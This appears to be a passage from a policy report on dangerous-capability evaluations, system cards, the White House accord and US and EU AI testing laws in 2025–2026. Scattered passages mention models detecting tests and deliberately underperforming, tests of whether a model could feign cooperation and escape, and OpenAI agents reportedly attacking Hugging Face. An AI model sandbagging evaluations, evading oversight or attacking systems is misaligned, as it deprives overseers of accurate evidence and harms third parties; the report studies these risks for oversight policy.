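Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against extreme AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, but METR's list matches the institute's findings on which signatories published a framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe. Independent researchers can study an open model more freely, but a developer cannot recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for Mistral than for its closed rivals.

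Even the leading companies' testing is limited. The institute found that no company had run uplift trials with human participants on the flagship models it examined, and that almost none had an independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after broad use inside the company. Testing "before release" had come to mean testing before the public got the model, by which time many employees were already using it.

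### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The government did not publish the framework for these reviews, and in a coalition letter of 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has skipped a step.

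That month, after incidents in which AI agents had acted in ways their developers did not intend, Anthropic announced the first arrangement to embed outside evaluators in an AI company. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, staff from the consulting firm Accenture will have access much like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was interested in something similar. Embedded evaluators could see how a company uses a model internally and would not have to fit their work into the last days before a launch. But Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

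Evaluators usually get very little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment as a result. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio published its conditions against that figure, so readers can see that it had a fifth of the recommended time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

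On 29 September Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities, including those relevant to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and its behaviour;
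- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

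The accord goes further on outside scrutiny than the Seoul text, which left it to each company's judgement. But none of its layers sets a threshold at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Auditors will report to each company's own board, so the public may never learn what they find.

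All six companies had already published safety frameworks, so the accord did not bring in any developer that lacked one. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, though both companies had signed the Seoul commitments. In November, Business Standard reported that developers still did much of the testing in-house.

### Whether evaluations caused the change

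The influence of evaluation work is clearest in the wording of the Seoul commitments, which have the same if-then structure as METR's 2023 proposal and Anthropic's first policy. Their thresholds would also be useless if nobody could test for them. People who worked on evaluations therefore supplied much of what governments asked companies to promise.

Test results probably did not cause most companies to publish their frameworks. The number of frameworks that METR compared rose from three to twelve around the Paris deadline, then stayed there for the rest of 2025 even though models kept improving. If companies had been responding to their tests, more should have published as the results became more worrying. The timing fits a public promise with a deadline. Of the 13 original signatories that were not in METR's first comparison, seven later published a framework. Some of the seven might have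 done so without the promise, since companies that sign such pledges are probably more willing than most to publish.

Test results may have had a more direct effect on the June executive order. Trump signed it eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed governments, and the order focused on cyber security. But Mythos Preview had also found flaws in widely used software, which might have worried officials even without a formal evaluation.

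Companies made the September promises after accidents. They could turn to outside evaluators as a remedy because such groups already existed and had methods, so the earlier work shaped the response even if it did not prompt it.

Legal requirements make the later evidence harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies published and updated fuller frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so continued publication doesn't show whether a company is following the norm or avoiding a fine.

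## System cards and what the public learns from test reports

A company can publish a test report on the day it releases a model and still tell outsiders very little. Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations claim that published results reduce information asymmetry, the gap between what a developer knows about its model and what everyone else knows. How much a system card narrows that gap depends on whether readers can check the results and whether they notice when some are missing.

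### Why a company would publish bad results

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller can have an interest in revealing what it knows even if no law requires it. Their argument assumes that buyers can verify whatever the seller discloses, so the seller can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose every new model has a risk score from 0 to 100, scores are spread evenly over that range, and only a model's developer knows its score. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume a score of 50 for every model, so developers with lower scores gain by publishing. Outsiders then know that the remaining scores lie between 50 and 100, and they assume 75. Developers between 50 and 75 now gain by publishing too, which raises the assumed score for the rest to 87.5. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

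Fewer developers publish if publishing harms them or if readers are inattentive. Suppose publishing takes staff time and helps rivals, which together harm a developer as much as 10 extra points of perceived risk. If t is the highest score at which publishing is still worthwhile, then t + 10 = (t + 100)/2, so t = 80 and the worst fifth of developers stay silent. Now suppose publishing does no such harm, but half of readers do not notice when a developer stays silent and still assume a score of 50. Then t = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (t + 100)/2, so t is about 67 and the worst third stay silent.

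| Conditions | Silent developers | Average score readers assume for them | Their actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs 10 points, every reader notices silence | Worst fifth | 90 | 90 |
| Publishing is free, half of readers notice | Worst third | 67 | 83 |
| Publishing is free, no reader notices | Worst half | 50 | 75 |

When cost keeps some developers from publishing test results, readers can still judge those developers correctly on average, but readers who don't notice the missing results will be too optimistic. Laws such as California's now limit developers' choice to stay silent.

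The argument fails completely if readers cannot verify disclosures, because a developer with a score of 90 can claim 20, and readers have no reason to believe any developer's score. A more likely problem with system cards is that a developer reports a true score from a weak test, which readers may mistake for the result of a thorough one.

Someone also has to react to bad news, and in the original argument buyers do because they lose money on a bad product. But most victims of a pandemic or a cyberattack would not be the developer's customers, and some customers may prefer a model that scores higher on a hacking test. Pressure to publish worrying results therefore has to come from governments, journalists, investors or a company's own staff, who must also know that a result exists. A developer that never ran a test has nothing to publish, so pressure to disclose could discourage testing unless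 people also expect developers to run tests.

### Stein-Perlman's review of 2025

Companies were already publishing many test results by mid-2025. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their models' scores, which often seemed high, showed that the models were safe.

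Stein-Perlman's biology examples came from all three companies. OpenAI thought its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. It published four tests for o3, which scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or beat human experts on the others, but it didn't explain why it thought o3 still fell short. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores to compare them to. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 safe enough to release without its stronger protections, and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a less capable model can still be dangerous.

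The cyber results had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, yet its Deep Research tool solved 70% of them. The company did not state what score it would have considered dangerous. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, without giving the scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Stein-Perlman granted that Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest safety, but that company also named no threshold.

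He also gave evidence of weak elicitation:

- On some AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better techniques and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

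The last example shows how much a scoring rule matters. A model with a 15% chance of passing on a single try has about a 73% chance of passing at least once in eight independent tries. Readers who see only the final score cannot tell which rule produced it.

Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. They show that large underestimates happen, but not how often. His complaint about missing explanations is better supported, since anyone can check the reports for the reasoning. In the discussion below his post, he also doubted that test results would much affect companies' safeguards or releases. He was too pessimistic in at least two cases, since Anthropic had just added protections to Opus 4, and OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra because of its tests.

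### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, shows how much of this had changed 15 months later. Among other things, it covers whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI research. The company's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress or models that could replace its researchers.

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rated Opus 5.5's research ability as equal to or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1 and judged the model far from able to replace the company's researchers. It added that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development", and that outside testing was consistent with its conclusion.

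| Claim | Basis | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Research ability is close to that of Mythos 5.1 | Tests of the models | Anyone can run public research tasks on Opus 5.5 |
| The model is far from replacing researchers | Anthropic's judgement of what its staff do | Whether the model fails at comparable work elsewhere |
| AI has not doubled the pace of development | Anthropic's internal measures | Nothing, without access to the company |
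| Outside testing agrees | METR's evaluation | METR's published summary |

The third claim matters most and is the hardest to check. To decide whether an acceleration is "AI-attributable", Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. More staff or more computing power would also speed up the research. Anthropic has to judge how long a faster pace must last to count as "sustained". Its researchers can make these judgements better than anyone else, but they have an interest in the answer.

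Outside testing supported the card less than its wording might suggest. METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. For its capability tests, METR had ten business days of access, half of what the AEF-1 standard often calls for, and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public competition in training a small language model, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wrote the first draft of its summary without payment, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

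In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stated outright that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the September summary, it gave the number 2 and described what its measures did not show. The summary is more useful to readers because it makes clear what the measures were meant to detect, but it is a weaker assurance because measures can miss a real acceleration.

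Six weeks after the Opus 5.5 card, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new system cards in his newsletter, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the estimate was a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. It concerned a later model that Anthropic used internally, so it does not contradict the Opus 5.5 card, but it is very close to 2. As an illustration, if 1.9 is the median, the chance of a factor above 3 is 5%, and the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), then the chance that the true factor is above 2 is about 43%.

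When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's assessment, it decided that the model did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz argued that the company could not say this with confidence after METR's report. The two could agree on every number and still disagree about how sure a company must be before it declares a model below a threshold. Anthropic had added protections to Opus 4 because it could not make a good enough case that the model was below a threshold. Under that standard, a company would treat a 43% chance that a model had crossed the threshold as a crossing.

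### Whether reports have improved

Companies now explain more of their reasoning. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic said why it did not think the model could help create novel chemical or biological weapons, the threshold it calls CB-2. It said that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of explanation.

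He had also asked companies to say what result would change their minds, which they still rarely do. In a biology exercise for the Mythos 5.2 card, no report that expert teams produced with the model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but he wanted to know what higher number would have met it. Without that number, readers can see that the measure is rising but not how close it is to the threshold.

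Progress also varies between companies. In his review *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" beside Anthropic's much longer ones. However, OpenAI's later account of Astra described both the definition of Critical and the attacks that led the company to apply it, so readers could compare the two. A short card that states its thresholds can be more useful than a long one that omits them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests, and recommended greater transparency where reporting was still limited.

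The largest improvement is that outsiders have begun to review Anthropic's arguments as well as its models. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's case that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

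A third review was much more critical. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR (2026) examined that argument in May and thought the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate it entirely.

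METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. A reader with only Anthropic's report would have had weak grounds for that conclusion, though it was probably correct. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version, so the review had some effect.

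### What reports leave out

A system card describes a model that a company is releasing, but the company may already be using a stronger one. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate of 1.9 was for a model Anthropic called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 was a variant of Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released version. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving AI therefore needs information about models that have no system card. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some of these models, but Anthropic does not publish a report for each new internal model.

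Test reports also commonly omit details of elicitation, which can affect ordinary performance comparisons too. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Andreas Maier (2026) examined Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5, which compares it with Opus 5 on nine measures. On one test of scientific work, the score rises from 29.0% to 58.7%. Anthropic said it had tested at maximum effort, but according to Maier it did not give the effort setting for Opus 5's scores. He stressed that he had no evidence of manipulation. Opus 5 was still on sale, so others could rerun the comparison at known settings, but they could not find out which setting Anthropic had used.

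Readers often know too little about the testers as well. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the type of access they had to the model.

Some omissions are deliberate. Detailed biological test questions could help an attacker, and any published question may end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Omissions made for commercial secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still lack the missing evidence, but they know it is missing, which prevents the inattention described in the second and third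 rows of the earlier table.

In a 2026 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that companies present their assessments of models' behaviour as more reliable than they are. It said the tests of whether a model could act covertly seemed weak, because models can probably tell when they are being tested, testers may not have drawn out the models' full ability, and a model could deliberately underperform.

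### What to share, and when

Stein-Perlman's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) collects recommendations for companies. It recommends that they publish their results, methods and, where safe, test questions. It also recommends that they show their elicitation is good, for example by running the same model with the best public software for directing it and comparing the scores. For dangerous questions, Stein-Perlman suggests sharing the full set privately with governments, outside evaluators and other developers, and publishing a small, partly random sample. He also wants outside evaluators to receive a version of the model that has no filters and is trained not to refuse, and to be free to publish what they find.

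*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), by University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, builds on the Seoul commitments and argues for sharing information even earlier.

| Stage | Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Share the expected dates, computing power and capability level, and say who will test the model and for how long (Belfield) | Governments and testers can prepare |
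| During training | Test for abilities that would matter if someone stole the weights (Stein-Perlman) | Security can keep up with the model |
| Before use inside the company | Test whether the model could pretend to be cooperative and escape (Stein-Perlman) | Staff do not give a dangerous model access to company systems |
| Before release | Test for misuse (Stein-Perlman) | Safeguards can be ready for the public |
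| After release | Repeat the tests, roughly every three months (Stein-Perlman) | Results reflect better elicitation |

Belfield's proposal would fix two of the weaknesses in the disclosure argument. Once a company has announced which evaluators will test a model and when, people know to expect results and notice if none appear. Outsiders could also check the company's forecast of a model's ability against its planned computing power, data and training time, which should roughly match. Belfield also expected people to compare companies that reported clearly with those that were vague.

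This would put companies at a disadvantage, since rivals could infer release dates and costs. Belfield would let companies give some details only to their home governments. He thought the paperwork would be a small burden, because companies already have the information.

### Whether a flawed report is better than none

Defenders of the tests reply to critics such as Stein-Perlman that publishing even a flawed report lets people criticise it. His own review is good evidence for this, because he could show that Anthropic had underestimated Sonnet 3.6 only because both Anthropic and METR had published scores. The researchers who raised Meta's score from 5% to 100% also needed Meta's tests. METR's review of the February Risk Report led to planned changes because Anthropic had written down an argument that METR could criticise.

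The reply assumes that people hear the criticism in time. METR's review appeared on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Until then, anyone who had read only the February report might have trusted a survey that provided little evidence. This is the same false reassurance as in the invented Astra example, except that the person misled is a customer or a lawmaker instead of the developer.

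Published test reports are most useful when they include enough detail for an outsider to redo part of the work. A company that publishes only a conclusion can claim credit for openness while giving critics little to examine. The redacted November assessment was somewhere in between, since readers got METR's judgement but little of the evidence.

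## Testing requirements in law, from California to Congress

In 2023, METR called voluntary safety policies a first step towards regulation. Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations still expect legislators to accept testing more readily than direct limits on AI, and the record since 2024 partly supports them. Legislators have passed several laws that require developers to describe their tests and publish the results, but in the United States, attempts to give regulators or courts the power to block a release after a bad test result have failed or stalled.

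### California's vetoed bill and its successor

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests and, from 2026, to have an independent audit every year.

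Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to the threshold can't have been decisive. The two bills differed more in what they required of developers.

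Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess models against them. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of those assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

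Many of these companies had already promised most of this in Seoul, so SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, as METR had hoped. But it dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model and its annual audit requirement. A developer can comply with SB 53 by writing a weak framework and following it.

### What the laws passed since then require

| Law | Duty on evaluations | Outside check |
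|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework with capability thresholds; publish results at release | None required, but developers must disclose outsiders' part in the assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | A new state office oversees developers |
| Illinois SB 315, passed in 2026 | Closely related to California's | Annual third-party audit from 2028 |
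| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 for general-purpose models | Evaluate the riskiest models, including by adversarial testing, and document the results | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself |

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. Like SB 1047, that version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required them to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law follows California's closely. A later bill in the New York Assembly would have officials accredit outside verifiers to check whether developers comply with their own frameworks.

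According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits. Virginia has passed a law that only directs officials to study whether independent verification would work.

The EU AI Act is more demanding about the tests. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

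The European law is good evidence that strong testing duties can pass. It does little to show that they develop from lighter ones, because negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published the first safety framework.

### Capabilities that general benchmarks miss

Developers can meet a legal duty to use standardised tests only if such tests exist. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether they exist for the capabilities and behavioural tendencies named in the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the EU rules. The study used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by what each question tests.

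| Capability named in the code | Questions, out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Most of the questions related to a model's tendency to make things up, so a developer that relied on these benchmarks would have almost no evidence about the dangers most central to the European rules.

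The exact counts are uncertain. Prandi and colleagues compared the sorting model's judgements with human ones on a sample of 597 questions and found substantial agreement. But if only 17 questions in the whole collection concern weapons, a sample of that size has about a 5% chance of including even one, so the comparison can't measure how often the model missed them. The conclusion that such questions are rare is more certain, because even if the true figure were fifty times higher, they would make up less than half a percent of the total.

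The study also leaves out specialised tests, even though its survey of company reports found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio. The Virology Capabilities Test, AISI's simulated networks and self-replication tasks, and METR's research tasks measure abilities that the six benchmarks miss. These tests are state of the art in the sense of the European law, but they are hardly standardised, because a few organisations run most of them, keep many of the questions private and have no agreed way to score a model that cheats.

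### Mandatory testing in Congress

The US Congress has considered stronger measures than any state, though none has become law. A Senate bill from the session that ended in January 2025 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test AI models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a model, even as open source, without taking part in the testing program. The minimum fine for refusing would be $1 million a day.

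As reported, the bill sets no score that a model must reach. Within 360 days the department would use what it had learned to propose permanent rules, such as standards and licences, and would have to update the plan every year. It would also prepare options as drastic as nationalisation in case testing suggested that superintelligence was likely. The programme would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Of all the American bills, this one most directly treats testing as a step towards stronger regulation.

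Daniel Ho, of Stanford University, cautioned that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough". He also wanted a system for reporting harm after release. The bill only partly provides this, through the department's annual updates to Congress.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes a voluntary approach and opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that federal agencies must develop classified tests of cyber ability and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this process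 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

This scheme uses a capability test to decide which models it covers, whereas the state laws and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill use training compute. It partly answers Habryka's complaint that nobody had worked out how a law could take effect when a model passed a capability test. But companies can ignore the scheme, and outsiders cannot check its threshold, which is classified.

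The administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and industry worried about its effect on innovation, according to the consulting firm EY. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR, reported that industry still feared the voluntary system in the signed version would later become mandatory. So opponents of regulation also think that testing leads to stronger rules.

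### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, sets duties that increase with a developer's size. Its financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Duties on evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish its risk assessments and their results by the day of release |
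| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Also publish and follow a framework with risk thresholds, and have an outsider audit compliance every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Also hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, while the verifier checks whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, a judgment SB 53 leaves to the developer. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks. Verifiers would examine internal use of models as well as releases, and would see unredacted material. This would have helped with Anthropic's redacted November assessment, because the company could still have withheld evidence from the public but not from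 the verifier.

The standard for "good enough" is looser than it sounds. Safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, so anticipated benefits of $20 billion would meet the standard. The model would still meet it if the developer declined to use a $50 million safeguard that could remove most of the danger. By the arithmetic applied earlier to GPT-6 Astra, the developer should obviously pay for that safeguard. The under secretary's minimum requirements might close this gap.

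The bill deals better with the problem of models outgrowing tests. Licence applicants must explain how their methods will keep pace with new models, and the under secretary must revoke a licence if new technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete. Officials would have to act quickly, though, because a test can become outdated in the six months that could pass between a verifier's reports. METR declared the upper range of its time-horizon suite unreliable 14 weeks after releasing it.

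Developers' public reports could still mislead. They must list each risk assessment, its result and how far outsiders took part, but the required contents do not include elicitation. The bill does forbid developers from knowingly giving a false impression in these reports.

Under the bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, which the secretary could renew only with a fresh finding. Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. A bad test result could therefore stop a release, but only if an official judged that catastrophe was imminent.

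### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the strictest testing bill on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. According to MeriTalk, reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release.

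If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This clause protects companies from indefinite delays by the agency, but it makes the law's strength depend on the agency's staff. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that the AEF-1 standard often calls for. If the law had covered all three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September, the NSA would have had three reviews due at once.

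### Why sponsors chose testing

Testing appeals to politicians who disagree about how dangerous AI is, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument for conditional rules. Hawley said his bill would ensure that Congress and the public "can be better informed about potential risks". He and Blumenthal wanted later rules to be based on evidence from tests rather than companies' marketing or worst-case speculation.

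The FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave more practical reasons for supporting it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Scott Franklin, a Republican, liked that the bill would spare start-ups. Scott Peters, a Democrat, preferred one national standard to fifty state ones. Suhas Subramanyam, also a Democrat, said the bill was imperfect but could pass, and called it "only the first step".

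Gottheimer argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. When he announced his bill in September, he said it was not "about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits. But industry objected even to the voluntary reviews in the June order. Companies more readily accept duties to report on tests they run themselves than tests that a government runs.

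### Tests, incidents and public alarm

The response to Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a model's abilities prompting action. On 5 May, four weeks after Anthropic announced the model, CAISI signed new voluntary testing agreements with developers. Six days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for mandatory reviews and for government contracts to go only to companies that passed, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The June order kept reviews voluntary.

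Incidents led to a different kind of bill, mostly focused on controlling AI systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and days later Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and allow the government to order them to do so. In September, Gottheimer and Lawler cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which concerns ways to track and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

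The FRONTIER Act's main ideas came before the attack. Obernolte and Trahan had already included independent verification in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they published on 4 June. The attack still helped them argue for the bill, and the Republican Erin Houchin cited it in July. None of the six sponsors quoted in the July statement mentioned a test score.

In June, before the summer's incidents, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cited an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey does not show that people wanted testing in particular.

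Gottheimer's NSA bill is harder to attribute to a single cause. He announced it on 18 September, two months after the attack and six days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Trump dismissed such calls and described claims that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

### After the midterm elections

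The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question covered AI and data centres together, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so a large part of the concern may be about electricity and land.

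No federal testing bill had become law by 1 December. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors, and Obernolte had hoped that a package including it would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees. Any bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

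The new majorities make a vote more likely but do not guarantee a law. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lennett (2026) reported in March, in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, that the White House has also opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly.

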